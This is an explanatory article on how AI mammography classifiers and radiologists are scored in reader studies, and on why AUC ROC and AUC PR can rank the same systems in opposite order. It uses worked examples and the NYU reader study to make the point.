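# Comparing AI mammography classifiers with radiologists: what AUC ROC and AUC PR each show

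## How mammogram readers and classifiers are scored

Screening mammography uses X-rays to find breast tumours early in women who have no symptoms. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, decides whether the woman can wait until the next round or should come back for more tests. AI classifiers for this task are neural networks trained on large numbers of mammograms with known outcomes, and they output a score for how likely cancer is. To compare them with people, researchers run reader studies, in which several readers, usually radiologists, interpret a set of exams under test conditions and the classifier processes the same images. Researchers usually summarise the results with the area under the ROC curve (AUC ROC). Some also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC PR), and the two measures can rank the same classifier and radiologists in opposite order.

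### The exam and the true answer

A standard exam has four images, two of each breast. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* calls the two views the top view (craniocaudal, or CC) and the side view (mediolateral oblique, or MLO). Two angles help because tissue overlaps in a flat image, and a lesion that looks harmless from one direction may look suspicious from the other. Most women have nothing in either view that calls for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in the German programme called back 41.9 of every 1,000 women. Of the same 1,000, 10.4 had a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a sample of tissue, and 6.2 were found to have cancer.

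To score a reading, researchers need to know which breasts had cancer, and they rely on pathology to confirm cancer. *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (Wu, Phang and colleagues, 2019) used 229,426 exams from New York University (NYU) and labelled a breast malignant if a biopsy within 120 days of the exam found cancer.

It is harder to confirm that a breast is free of cancer, because doctors do not normally biopsy one that looks healthy. Wu and colleagues treated every breast without a matching biopsy as cancer-free. This is practical, but some of those women may have had an undetected tumour, and longer follow-up reveals more of these. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* reports that 558 of 2,033 cancers (27.4%) in Danish screening were interval cancers, which surface between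 one screening round and the next. A study with only four months of follow-up will count many such breasts as healthy and lower the score of any reader or classifier that flagged them. Other studies used longer follow-up. Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, followed women in five US registries for 12 months. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, used exams from a British quality-assurance test and required a normal follow-up at three years.

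Biopsy can also reveal lesions that a mammogram does not show. Wu and colleagues asked radiologists to outline the biopsied lesions with access to the pathology reports. In about a third of the exams, the radiologists could not see the lesion, which ultrasound or MRI had found. This happened more often with benign lesions than with malignant ones, but when a cancer is not visible on the mammogram, a reader or classifier can get the answer right only by luck.

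### Breasts, exams and lesions

The same readings get different scores depending on whether each breast or each exam counts as one case. Wu and colleagues scored each breast separately, so the 720 exams in their reader study became 1,440 cases, 62 of them malignant. Onega and colleagues scored whole exams, so a flagged exam counted as correct if the woman turned out to have cancer in either breast.

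Lesion-level scoring is stricter than breast-level scoring. Taib and colleagues counted a tumour as found only if the reader's mark fell inside an outline that experts had drawn from the pathology report and the reader's rating was high enough for a callback. A reader who flags a breast because of a harmless shadow but misses the tumour beside it gets credit at breast level but not at lesion level. The average reader caught 87.5% of the cancers when scored by breast and 83.2% when scored by lesion. The commercial classifier in the same study caught 88.7% by breast and 87.5% by lesion.

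Some classifiers score each image separately, so researchers also need a rule for combining the scores from a breast's views. Stadnick, Witowski and colleagues (2021) average them in *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers*, while Taib and colleagues use the highest.

Scoring by exam instead of by breast also changes how common cancer is in the test set. In the NYU reader study, 62 of 1,440 breasts had cancer, a prevalence of 4.3%. Based on the breakdown that Stadnick and colleagues give, 60 of the 720 exams showed cancer, or 8.3%. The AUC PR expected from random guessing is about equal to the prevalence, so it nearly doubles for the same women and images.

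### From a score to a decision

A classifier's user has to choose a threshold, and any breast that scores at or above it is flagged. Taib and colleagues tested Lunit Insight MMG, which gives each suspicious spot a score from 0 to 100. Its developer recommends a callback at 10 or more, but the scale is the developer's own, and a score of 10 need not mean a 10% chance of cancer. At that threshold, the software flagged 282 of the 318 breasts with cancer and left 87.4% of the breasts without cancer unflagged. Lowering the threshold to 4.5 caught 11 more cancers but raised more false alarms, reducing the share of cancer-free breasts left unflagged to about 79%, the same as for the average human reader.

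Radiologists in the clinic assign mammograms to categories, which in the United States come from BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System maintained by the American College of Radiology. Category 1 means a normal mammogram, 2 a benign finding, 3 a probably benign one, 4 a suspicious one and 5 a finding highly suggestive of malignancy. Category 6 is for cancers already confirmed by biopsy. Category 0 means that the assessment is incomplete, and the latest edition, the *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025), splits it by whether additional images or earlier ones for comparison are missing.

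The BI-RADS numbers do not run in order from safe to dangerous, because category 0, the lowest, is a reason to call a woman back. Onega and colleagues count an initial 0, 3, 4 or 5 as a positive screening result and exclude exams in category 6. The British scale is simpler to use as a ranking because it runs in order from 1 (normal) to 5 (malignant), and a score of 3 or more means a callback.

A scale with only a few categories gives only a few possible thresholds, which affects both areas under the curve. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore advises makers of detection software, in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), that a finer scale of 7 or 100 points may suit an ROC analysis. Wu and colleagues asked each reader for a probability of cancer from 0% to 100% for each breast, based on its most suspicious finding. Researchers can then vary the threshold on a reader's estimates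 as they would on a classifier's scores. But they can't tell from the estimates which threshold the reader would use in practice, since a radiologist who writes down 15% may or may not call that woman back. For this reason, the FDA wants sensitivity and specificity to come from an explicit decision by the reader.

### One threshold: the confusion table

Suppose a test set contains 1,050 breasts, 50 with cancer and 1,000 without, and a classifier scores each of them from 0 to 100. With the threshold at 40, the results might look like this:

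| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 160 (false positives) | 200 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 840 (true negatives) | 850 |
| Total | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 |

This is a confusion table. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, list the measures that people derive from it, of which four matter here:

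- Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of cancers flagged: 40 / 50 = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of cancer-free breasts left alone: 840 / 1,000 = 84%.
- The false positive rate is the share of cancer-free breasts flagged: 160 / 1,000 = 16%. It always equals 1 minus specificity.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged breasts that have cancer: 40 / 200 = 20%.

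The data of Onega and colleagues, for example, include 1,843,591 ordinary digital mammography exams. Radiologists flagged 9,822 of the 11,212 exams with cancer, a sensitivity of 87.6%, and their specificity was 90.2%. They flagged 189,552 exams in all, so precision was 5.2%, meaning about one callback in nineteen led to a cancer diagnosis.

Precision also depends on which decision counts as a flag. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, an ongoing set of US benchmarks, has separate precision measures for abnormal screening results, recommended biopsies and biopsies performed. In Onega and colleagues' data, these were 5.2%, 27.9% and 31.7%, respectively. A classifier that reads only the screening images should be compared with the 5.2% figure, because the women counted in the other two have already had further tests.

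"Recall" has two meanings. In machine learning, it is another name for sensitivity, and the precision-recall curve takes its name from that usage. In a breast clinic, the "recall rate" is the share of all screened women, with or without cancer, who are asked to return. In the US data above, sensitivity was 87.6% and the recall rate was 10.3%. Unlike high sensitivity, a high recall rate is usually undesirable. "Callback" is a less ambiguous word for the clinical event.

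### All thresholds: the two curves

A confusion table describes a single operating point, the result of one chosen threshold. Moving the threshold in the example gives others:

| Threshold | Cancers flagged (of 50) | Cancer-free breasts flagged (of 1,000) | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 5 | 40% | 0.5% | 80% |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 60% | 3% | 50% |
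| 40 | 40 | 160 | 80% | 16% | 20% |
| 20 | 45 | 405 | 90% | 40.5% | 10% |
| 0 | 50 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 4.8% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that no breast is flagged. In the example, it climbs almost straight up to 40% sensitivity, bends to the right through 60% and 80%, and flattens towards the top right corner, where every breast is flagged.

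The precision-recall curve has sensitivity on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. Here it starts at 80% precision and 40% sensitivity, and precision drops through 50%, 20% and 10% as the threshold comes down. It ends at 4.8%, the share of cancers in the whole set. Saito and Rehmsmeier point out that each point on this curve corresponds to exactly one point on the ROC curve, since both are plotted from the same confusion tables.

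Joining the five ROC points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.88. This is the chance that a randomly chosen breast with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen breast without cancer, with ties counting as half. The example contains 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 such pairs, and the classifier puts about 43,900 of them in the right order.

AUC PR is the average precision over all levels of sensitivity. If the breasts are sorted from highest score to lowest, the precision at each cancer is the share of breasts up to and including that one that had cancer. The average of those 50 shares is very close to AUC PR, which is about 0.52 in the example.

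Joining points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines gives the wrong precision between them. Halfway between the thresholds of 60 and 40, with 35 cancers flagged, one would expect 95 false positives (midway between 30 and 160). Precision there is 35 / 130, or 27%, but a straight line would put it at 35%. Saito and Rehmsmeier give the general formula and warn that the error can mislead when the points are far apart.

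AUC ROC and AUC PR depend only on how the scores rank the breasts. Researchers can therefore compare a classifier's scores with a radiologist's percentages even if one set is systematically higher than the other.

A perfect ranking scores 1 on both measures, but random guessing scores differently on each. Someone who flags breasts at random will, at any threshold, flag about the same fraction of the cancers as of the healthy breasts, so the ROC curve is a diagonal line and the area under it is 0.5, however rare cancer is. The precision of random flags is on average the prevalence. Flagging a tenth of the example set at random should catch about 5 cancers among 105 breasts, and flagging half should catch about 25 among 525, which is 4.8% in both cases. Guessing therefore has an AUC PR of 0.048 in the example, 0.043 on the NYU reader set when researchers score breasts, and 0.083 when they score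 exams. An AUC PR of 0.3 is about seven times the guessing score on the NYU breasts, but it would be below the guessing score of 0.5 on a set in which half the cases have cancer.

### Why reader studies add cancers

In the US data of Onega and colleagues, 0.6% of digital mammography exams were from women with cancer. At that rate, a reader would have to read about 10,000 exams to see 60 with cancer, the number in the NYU reader study. British screening requires readers to interpret at least 5,000 mammograms a year, as Taib and colleagues note, so this would take each reader two years at the minimum rate. Researchers therefore use enriched sets, to which they have added cancers, difficult exams or both. The NYU readers were given 720 exams, including the 60 with cancer. Roughly half of the 720 had led to a biopsy, compared with 2.5% in the full NYU data set, so many of the cancer-free breasts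 were also harder to judge than those a radiologist usually sees.

Precision on an enriched set is a poor guide to precision in practice. The average reader in the British test had a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 79.2%, and about 60% of the breasts this reader flagged had cancer, based on counts reported by Taib and colleagues. US radiologists in everyday screening had the same sensitivity and a better specificity, but their precision was 5.2%. The British test counted breasts and the US study counted exams, but the gap in precision comes almost entirely from prevalence, which was 27% in the British test and 0.6% in US practice. The FDA guidance warns of this bias and adds that any correction requires a prevalence estimate from outside the study.

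Sensitivity, specificity and AUC ROC do not depend arithmetically on prevalence, but they can still shift. A set full of difficult exams will lower them. Readers may also behave differently once they notice or suspect that cancers are far more common than usual, which the FDA calls context bias. One remedy is to tell readers the proportion of cancers beforehand, as the researchers did in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a reader study with 129 malignant and 129 benign cases. They also treated their own precision and AUC PR figures with caution. Random guessing on that set would have scored 0.5 on both AUC ROC and AUC PR.

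## Why the two areas can rank the same systems in opposite order

AUC ROC and AUC PR can rank two systems in opposite order only if the systems' curves cross. Each ranking then depends on how much weight the area gives to different parts of the curve, and the weights become very unequal when cancer is rare.

### How precision depends on prevalence

Take a test set of n cases, where a case is a breast or an exam, and let π be the prevalence. At some threshold a system flags a share S of the cancers (its sensitivity) and a share F of the non-cancers (its false positive rate). The set contains πn cancers and (1 − π)n non-cancers, so the system flags πSn cancers and (1 − π)Fn non-cancers. Precision is the cancers' share of all flags, and n cancels out:

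precision = πS / (πS + (1 − π)F)

*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) derives the same formula from Bayes' rule. The formula is not specific to medicine. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (Pic, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for weather forecasts, where S is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate.

The formula is easier to read as odds. Dividing the cancers flagged by the non-cancers flagged gives

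precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × S / F

The ratio S / F depends on the system and its threshold, and π / (1 − π) depends on the test set. In the earlier example, the threshold of 40 had a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 16%, so S / F was 5. With 50 cancers and 1,000 non-cancers, the odds are 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so precision is 20%. At the same threshold, precision would be 83% with equal numbers of cancers and non-cancers, and about 3% at the 0.6% prevalence of US screening.

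The drop in precision can be even larger. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) hold sensitivity and specificity fixed and lower the prevalence from 50% to 0.1%. Precision falls from 88.9% to 0.8%, which matches the formula for S = 0.80 and F = 0.10.

We can therefore compare British and US readers at the same prevalence. At the British test's prevalence of 27%, the US sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 77% instead of 5.2%. At the US prevalence of 0.6%, the average British reader's sensitivity and specificity would give about 2.5% instead of 60%. The US figures give higher precision at any shared prevalence, but this does not show that the US radiologists are better readers, because they were reading ordinary exams and not a test set.

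A change in prevalence moves the precision-recall curve but not the ROC curve, provided, as Sameni notes, that cancers and non-cancers each keep the same distribution of scores. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with two groups of cases, one with 50% positives and one with 5%. Their ROC curves are identical, with an area of 0.934, but average precision is 0.918 in the balanced group and 0.463 in the other.

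Lower prevalence reduces the precision of every system, though, so the formula alone does not explain why two systems would change places.

### Opposite rankings require curves that cross

If two systems read the same test set at the same sensitivity, they flag the same number of cancers. The one that flags fewer non-cancers has both a lower false positive rate and higher precision. So at any single sensitivity, the ROC and PR plots rank the two systems in the same order, however rare cancer is.

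One curve dominates another if it lies on or above the other everywhere. In *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, Davis and Goadrich (2006) proved that, for a fixed number of positives and negatives, one curve dominates another in ROC space if and only if it dominates it in precision-recall space.

Suppose that system X dominates system Y on the ROC plot. Then at every sensitivity, X's false positive rate is no higher than Y's. Since both systems have flagged the same number of cancers at that sensitivity, and X has flagged no more non-cancers than Y, X's precision is at least as high. X therefore dominates on the precision-recall plot too. The same steps in reverse prove the other direction.

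Therefore, if X dominates Y, X has at least as large an area under both curves. The areas can rank the systems in opposite order only if the ROC curves cross, meaning that X has fewer false positives than Y at some levels of sensitivity and more at others. The precision-recall curves then cross at the same sensitivity, because two systems with the same sensitivity and number of false positives on the same test set also have equal precision.

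Pic and colleagues point out that when curves cross, no single forecast is best, and the choice depends on what the user needs. An area under the curve still ranks one higher because it averages over the whole range. The two areas may still agree on the ranking when curves cross, depending on how much each system gains where it is ahead and how each area weights those gains.

### What each area averages

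McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, wrote both areas as averages over the cancers. Pick one of the cancers at random and use its score, t, as the threshold. Let F(t) be the share of non-cancers that score higher than t, let Q(t) be the share of all cases that score higher, and let E stand for the average over all the cancers. Their Theorem 1 is:

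AUC ROC = 1 − E[F(t)]

AUC PR = 1 − (1 − π) × E[F(t) / Q(t)]

AUC ROC is 1 minus the unweighted average of the false positive rates measured with the threshold set at each cancer's score in turn. Each cancer raises sensitivity by the same amount, so this average equals the area above the ROC curve.

AUC PR divides each false positive rate F(t) by Q(t), the share of all cases scoring above the threshold t, before averaging over the cancers. If π is the share of cases that are cancers, flagged non-cancers make up (1 − π)F(t) of the test set, so (1 − π)F(t) / Q(t) is the share of flagged cases that are not cancer. This share equals 1 minus precision, and AUC PR is the average precision over the cancers.

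The division by Q(t) is what separates the two measures, apart from the constant 1 − π. If 1% of all cases score above a cancer, its false positive rate counts 100 times over. If half of them do, it counts twice. (On a finite test set, Q(t) has to include the cancer that sets the threshold, as average precision does. Otherwise a cancer at the very top would have no cases above it and the fraction would be 0 / 0.)

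When cancer is rare, the share of flagged exams that are false positives quickly approaches its maximum of 1. In a set with 990 non-cancers, if 99 of them score above the highest-scoring cancer, the false positive rate at that cancer is 10% and precision is 1 in 100. If 396 do, the false positive rate is 40% and precision is 1 in 397. That cancer's term in the AUC ROC average falls short of 1 by 0.10 in the first case and 0.40 in the second, which is four times as much. Its term in the AUC PR average falls short by almost the same amount in both cases, 0.990 and 0.997, because precision was already close to zero in the first.

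Theorem 2 concerns single errors in the ranking. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a non-cancer ranked directly above a cancer, and they correct it by swapping the two. Let f′ᵢ and f′ⱼ be the rankings after correcting mistake i or mistake j, where j is the one with the higher scores. Then:

AUC ROC(f′ᵢ) = AUC ROC(f′ⱼ)

AUC PR(f′ᵢ) < AUC PR(f′ⱼ)

Swapping a cancer case with the cancer-free case ranked just above it always adds the same amount to AUC ROC, but it adds more to AUC PR near the top of the ranking than further down.

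The result for AUC ROC follows from counting pairs. With P cancers and N non-cancers there are P × N pairs, and a swap puts exactly one more of them in the right order, so AUC ROC rises by 1 / (P × N). For AUC PR, suppose the cancer is at rank r and is the kth cancer from the top. Precision at that cancer is k / r before the swap and k / (r − 1) after it. Precision at the other cancers stays the same, so average precision rises by

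k / (P × r × (r − 1))

In a set of 10 cancers and 990 non-cancers, swapping a top-ranked non-cancer with a cancer ranked second raises precision at that cancer from 50% to 100% and adds 0.05 to AUC PR. If the fourth cancer is at rank 400, directly below a non-cancer, swapping those two adds about 0.0000025, roughly 1/20,000 as much. Each swap adds about 0.0001 to AUC ROC.

The inequality for AUC PR has exceptions when AUC PR means average precision. The proof treats the gain as proportional to 1 / Q(t), but the swap also changes Q(t) slightly, and the exact gain depends on k as well as r. Suppose a list of ten cases has four non-cancers, then four cancers, then a non-cancer and a cancer. Moving the first cancer up one place raises precision there from 1/5 to 1/4, a gain of 0.050. Moving the last cancer up one place raises it from 5/10 to 5/9, a gain of 0.056. The lower correction gains slightly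 more because the run of four cancers above it has raised precision. When cancers are rare, precision usually falls further down the list, and the theorem is a good guide.

McDermott and colleagues use these results to dispute the common advice to prefer AUC PR whenever positives are rare, but the theorems describe only how the two areas behave.

### Two systems with ten cancers

Suppose 1,000 exams include 10 with cancer and 990 without. System A ranks three of the cancers above everything else and the other seven behind 396 non-cancers. System B ranks all ten cancers behind 99 non-cancers. The precision at the kth cancer is k divided by its rank, which is k plus the number of non-cancers ahead of it.

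| Cancer | Non-cancers ahead, A | Precision, A | Non-cancers ahead, B | Precision, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1/1 = 100% | 99 | 1/100 = 1.0% |
| 2nd | 0 | 2/2 = 100% | 99 | 2/101 = 2.0% |
| 3rd | 0 | 3/3 = 100% | 99 | 3/102 = 2.9% |
| 4th | 396 | 4/400 = 1.0% | 99 | 4/103 = 3.9% |
| 5th | 396 | 5/401 = 1.2% | 99 | 5/104 = 4.8% |
| 6th | 396 | 6/402 = 1.5% | 99 | 6/105 = 5.7% |
| 7th | 396 | 7/403 = 1.7% | 99 | 7/106 = 6.6% |
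| 8th | 396 | 8/404 = 2.0% | 99 | 8/107 = 7.5% |
| 9th | 396 | 9/405 = 2.2% | 99 | 9/108 = 8.3% |
| 10th | 396 | 10/406 = 2.5% | 99 | 10/109 = 9.2% |

For AUC ROC, the false positive rate at A's first three cancers is 0, and at the other seven it is 396 / 990 = 0.4. At all ten of B's cancers it is 99 / 990 = 0.1. So:

AUC ROC of A = 1 − (3 × 0 + 7 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.72

AUC ROC of B = 1 − (10 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.90

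For AUC PR, take the average of each precision column:

AUC PR of A = (3 + 0.121) / 10 ≈ 0.31

AUC PR of B = 0.519 / 10 ≈ 0.05

B has a much higher AUC ROC, but A's AUC PR is about six times B's. Their ROC curves cross at 30% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate. A has fewer false positives below that sensitivity, and B has fewer above it.

Which system is better depends on how many women a clinic calls back. If a clinic called back 42 of every 1,000 women, as the German programme did, A would find three cancers and B would find none. If it called back 109, slightly more than the US rate, B would find all ten and A would still find three.

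Davis and Goadrich constructed a similar pair of curves for 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The areas under their ROC curves were 0.813 and 0.875, and the areas under the matching precision-recall curves were 0.514 and 0.038. The system with the smaller ROC area ranked over half of the positives very high.

### The weight on each part of the curve

The size of the reversal comes from a difference in weights, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Is the new model better?*, worked out exactly. They showed that the gap between two systems on either measure is a weighted average of the same quantity, the difference between their false positive rates at each level of sensitivity. For AUC ROC, the weight is 1 everywhere. For AUC PR, the weight follows from subtracting one system's precision from the other's. If P_A and P_B are the precisions of the two systems at sensitivity S, and F_A and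 F_B are their false positive rates, then

P_A − P_B = [P_A × P_B × (1 − π) / (πS)] × (F_B − F_A)

and the part in square brackets is the weight. It is largest where sensitivity is low and both systems are precise, which usually means near the top of the ranking.

In the example, the weight at the third cancer is 1 × 0.029 × 99 / 0.3, or about 9.7. At the tenth cancer it is 0.025 × 0.092 × 99 / 1, or about 0.22. A's false positive rate at the third cancer is 0.1 lower than B's, which makes A's precision 97 percentage points higher. B's false positive rate at the tenth cancer is 0.3 lower than A's, but this makes B's precision less than 7 points higher.

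If cancers and non-cancers were equally common, and the systems kept the same sensitivities and false positive rates, the weights at those two levels of sensitivity would be 2.5 and 0.65. AUC PR would still favor the top of the ranking, but would give it about 4 times as much weight instead of 43.

### The same systems when cancer is more common

That change removes the reversal. Suppose the test set has 990 cancers and 990 non-cancers. A now ranks 297 cancers (30%) first and the other 693 behind 396 non-cancers, while B ranks all 990 behind 99 non-cancers. The ROC curves are unchanged, so AUC ROC is still 0.72 for A and 0.90 for B.

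With π = 0.5, the precision formula reduces to S / (S + F). Precision is 1 for the first 30% of A's cancers and S / (S + 0.4) for the rest. For B it is S / (S + 0.1) throughout. With this many cancers, an integral gives almost the same result as adding up the precision at each one:

AUC PR of A = 0.3 + ∫ S / (S + 0.4) dS, from 0.3 to 1 = 1 − 0.4 × ln(1.4 / 0.7) ≈ 0.72

AUC PR of B = ∫ S / (S + 0.1) dS, from 0 to 1 = 1 − 0.1 × ln(1.1 / 0.1) ≈ 0.76

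B is now ahead on both measures, even though the ROC curves cross exactly as before. To repeat the calculation at another prevalence, multiply the 0.4 and the 0.1 by (1 − π) / π wherever they appear:

| Prevalence | AUC PR of A | AUC PR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 27% (the British reader test) | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4.3% (breasts in the NYU reader study) | 0.35 | 0.17 |
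| 1% | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.6% (US screening) | 0.31 | 0.03 |

The AUC PR ranking of the two systems reverses at a prevalence of about 20%. B's AUC PR would be slightly higher than A's on a test set as enriched as the British one, but A's would be twice B's on a set like NYU's. AUC ROC would be 0.72 for A and 0.90 for B on both sets.

A ranks its first three cancers above every non-cancer, so precision at those cancers is 100% at any prevalence and A's AUC PR never drops below 0.30. B ranks 10% of the non-cancers above all of its cancers, so its precision at every cancer falls towards zero as non-cancers become more numerous. The example exaggerates the contrast, since a real classifier would probably place at least a few non-cancers among its top scores. Even one non-cancer at the top of A's list would cut the precision at its first three cancers to 50%, 67% and 75% and lower its AUC PR from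 0.31 to about 0.20.

### Where crossing curves come from

Less artificial score distributions also produce crossing curves. Suppose the scores of cancers and non-cancers each follow a bell curve, and the cancers' scores have a higher average and a wider spread. Some cancers will then score higher than nearly all the non-cancers, while others will have scores typical of non-cancers. A classifier that recognised one type of tumour almost perfectly and often missed another would produce scores like this.

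Yuan, Su and Zhu (2015), in *Threshold-Free Measures for Assessing the Performance of Medical Screening Tests*, calculated AUC PR for three such tests, which Wald and Bestwick had designed to have the same AUC ROC of 0.75. The tests differ in how widely the scores of people with the disease are spread, compared with the scores of people without it:

| Spread of scores among the diseased | Sensitivity at a 5% false positive rate | AUC PR at 50% prevalence | AUC PR at 9% | AUC PR at 1% |
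|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 24% | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 times as wide | 39% | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Twice as wide | 47% | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

When two tests have nearly the same AUC ROC, the one whose scores vary more among people with the disease can be slightly lower on AUC ROC but higher on AUC PR. Zhou and colleagues give an example. In both tests, the scores of people without the disease have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among people with the disease, the scores have a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 2 in the first test, and a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the second. At a prevalence of 5%, the first test is 0.007 lower on AUC ROC and 0.096 higher on AUC PR. Its lead on AUC PR grows as the prevalence falls.

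Zhou and colleagues also calculated how often the two measures conflict when researchers add a second marker to a risk model. Their 3,200 scenarios varied in marker strength and prevalence, and in every one both models were somewhat wrong about how the markers combine. Adding the marker lowered AUC ROC in 29 scenarios and AUC PR in 389, so only AUC PR fell in at least 360. Changes in the two measures became more closely correlated as prevalence rose towards 50%. In a separate set of scenarios where the larger model was exactly right, adding the marker always raised both measures.

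### Reversals in medical data

Yuan and colleagues found two blood proteins whose order on AUC PR depends on prevalence, much as the order of A and B does. The data came from 83 men with late-stage prostate cancer and 82 healthy men. The first protein had a higher AUC ROC than the second, 0.886 to 0.832, and a marginally higher AUC PR, 0.833 to 0.822. The researchers then imitated lower prevalence by copying the healthy men's data. With ten copies of each healthy man's data, AUC PR fell to 0.306 for the first protein and 0.512 for the second. With a hundred copies, it fell to 0.043 and 0.225. The AUC ROC estimates shifted slightly because of how the software handled tied scores, but their order did not change.

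The copies add no new information about healthy men. The sample includes only 82 healthy men, and protein levels higher than any of theirs could still be fairly common among thousands of others. Precision at 1% prevalence depends heavily on such cases. The experiment shows that changing prevalence alone can change the ranking on AUC PR, but it is weaker evidence about which protein would work better in screening.

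Zhou and colleagues compared two models that predict early ovarian failure in survivors of childhood cancer, using data on 875 women, 50 of whom had the condition. One model used the radiation dose prescribed to the abdomen and pelvis, and the other used an estimate of the dose that reached the ovaries. The prescribed-dose model had the higher AUC ROC (0.96 against 0.94) but the lower AUC PR (0.46 against 0.68).

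The difference was in the highest-risk group. The ovarian-dose model gave 37 women a risk of 50% or more, and 30 of them developed the condition. The prescribed-dose model put 13 women in that group, and 6 of them did. Further down the ranking, the prescribed-dose model did better on the cases that were hardest to detect, which was enough to make its AUC ROC slightly higher.

A smaller reversal appears in a mammography trial that compared digital images with film. More than 42,000 women had both types of mammogram, and radiologists rated each mammogram on a seven-point scale of malignancy. About 0.8% of the women were diagnosed with cancer within 15 months. Yuan and colleagues calculated a higher AUC ROC for digital (0.753, versus 0.735 for film) but a higher AUC PR for film (0.166, versus 0.144 for digital).

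The trial's counts show that the curves cross. At ratings of 5 or more, radiologists flagged more cancers on film (62) than on digital images (53), with nearly the same number of false positives (54 and 56). When ratings of 3 and 4 were also counted, they flagged more cancers on digital (187) than on film (171), again with similar false positives (3,207 and 3,178). But the 0.022 gap in AUC PR is about the size of the standard error on each figure, and Yuan and colleagues thought the two technologies probably had no clinically important difference.

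## A reader study with 14 readers and two neural networks

In a New York University (NYU) study, Wu and colleagues found a much clearer reversal when they compared a neural network with 14 people who read the same mammograms. The network's AUC ROC was higher than every reader's, but its AUC PR was below the readers' average. A second NYU network later scored above the average reader on both measures.

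### The exams and the readers

Wu and colleagues took the exams from their test set, the part of the NYU data they had kept out of training. It held 14,148 exams, of which 368 had led to a biopsy, according to Stadnick and colleagues. Wu and colleagues used 368 biopsied exams, apparently all of them, added 372 chosen at random from the rest, and shuffled the order. The first 20 exams were for practice, and the readers got no feedback on their answers. Of the remaining 720 exams, 60 showed cancer, 300 had led only to benign biopsies and 360 had not led to a biopsy.

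Scoring each breast separately gives 62 cancers among 1,440 cases. The 62 breasts contained 21 masses, 26 sets of calcifications (tiny specks of calcium), 12 asymmetries between the breasts and 4 distortions of the normal tissue pattern, with one breast counted twice. In the whole test set, 8 of the 62 malignant breasts had a cancer that radiologists could not find on the mammogram even with the pathology report. A reader who ranked the other 54 perfectly and these 8 at random would have an AUC ROC of about 0.94, so a perfect score was not realistic.

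Twelve of the readers were attending radiologists (fully qualified specialists) with 2 to 25 years of experience. The other two were a resident (a doctor still training in the specialty) and a medical student. All 14 readers gave each breast a probability of cancer from 0% to 100%.

The readers were given the same data as the network, which was only the images from a single exam. In a clinic, radiologists can often compare these with earlier mammograms. Wu and colleagues also point out that radiologists normally decide on a biopsy only after further images and possibly an ultrasound, so the study did not test exactly what they do in practice.

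The same group had run a smaller reader study two years earlier. In *High-Resolution Breast Cancer Screening with Multi-View Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geras et al., 2017), four experts chose the most likely BI-RADS category for each of 500 exams. The experts often disagreed with one another and with the recorded categories. As a committee they scored 0.704 on an ROC-type measure, while the 2017 network scored 0.688. But the recorded category, which counted as the correct answer, was another radiologist's opinion. The 2019 study used biopsy results instead, so it could measure how well people and networks found cancer.

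### The four-view network

The 2019 network processes the four images of an exam together. One part compares the top views of the left and right breasts and estimates the probability of cancer in each. Another part does the same with the side views, and the network averages the two estimates for each breast.

Wu and colleagues' main network also receives two heatmaps with each image, one showing how likely each area is to be malignant and the other how likely it is to be benign. To make these maps, they trained a separate network to classify small square patches of a mammogram, using outlines that radiologists had drawn around the biopsied lesions, and then moved it across each full image. The heatmaps raised the main network's AUC ROC on the full test set from 0.840 to 0.895. All of these figures are for an ensemble, which averages the scores of five copies of the network.

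The ensemble's AUC ROC was 0.876 on the reader-study exams and 0.850 on biopsied breasts alone. The cancers were almost the same in all three sets. The score fell because breasts with benign lesions suspicious enough to biopsy made up a growing share of the cancer-free breasts.

### The network against the readers

| | Network | Average reader | Range of readers | Standard deviation of readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
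| AUC ROC | 0.876 | 0.778 | 0.705–0.860 | 0.0435 |
| AUC PR | 0.318 | 0.364 | 0.244–0.453 | 0.0496 |

The network was 2.3 standard deviations above the average reader on AUC ROC and 0.9 below on AUC PR. None of the 14 readers beat the network on AUC ROC. If their AUC PR values followed a bell curve, 11 or 12 of them would have beaten it on AUC PR.

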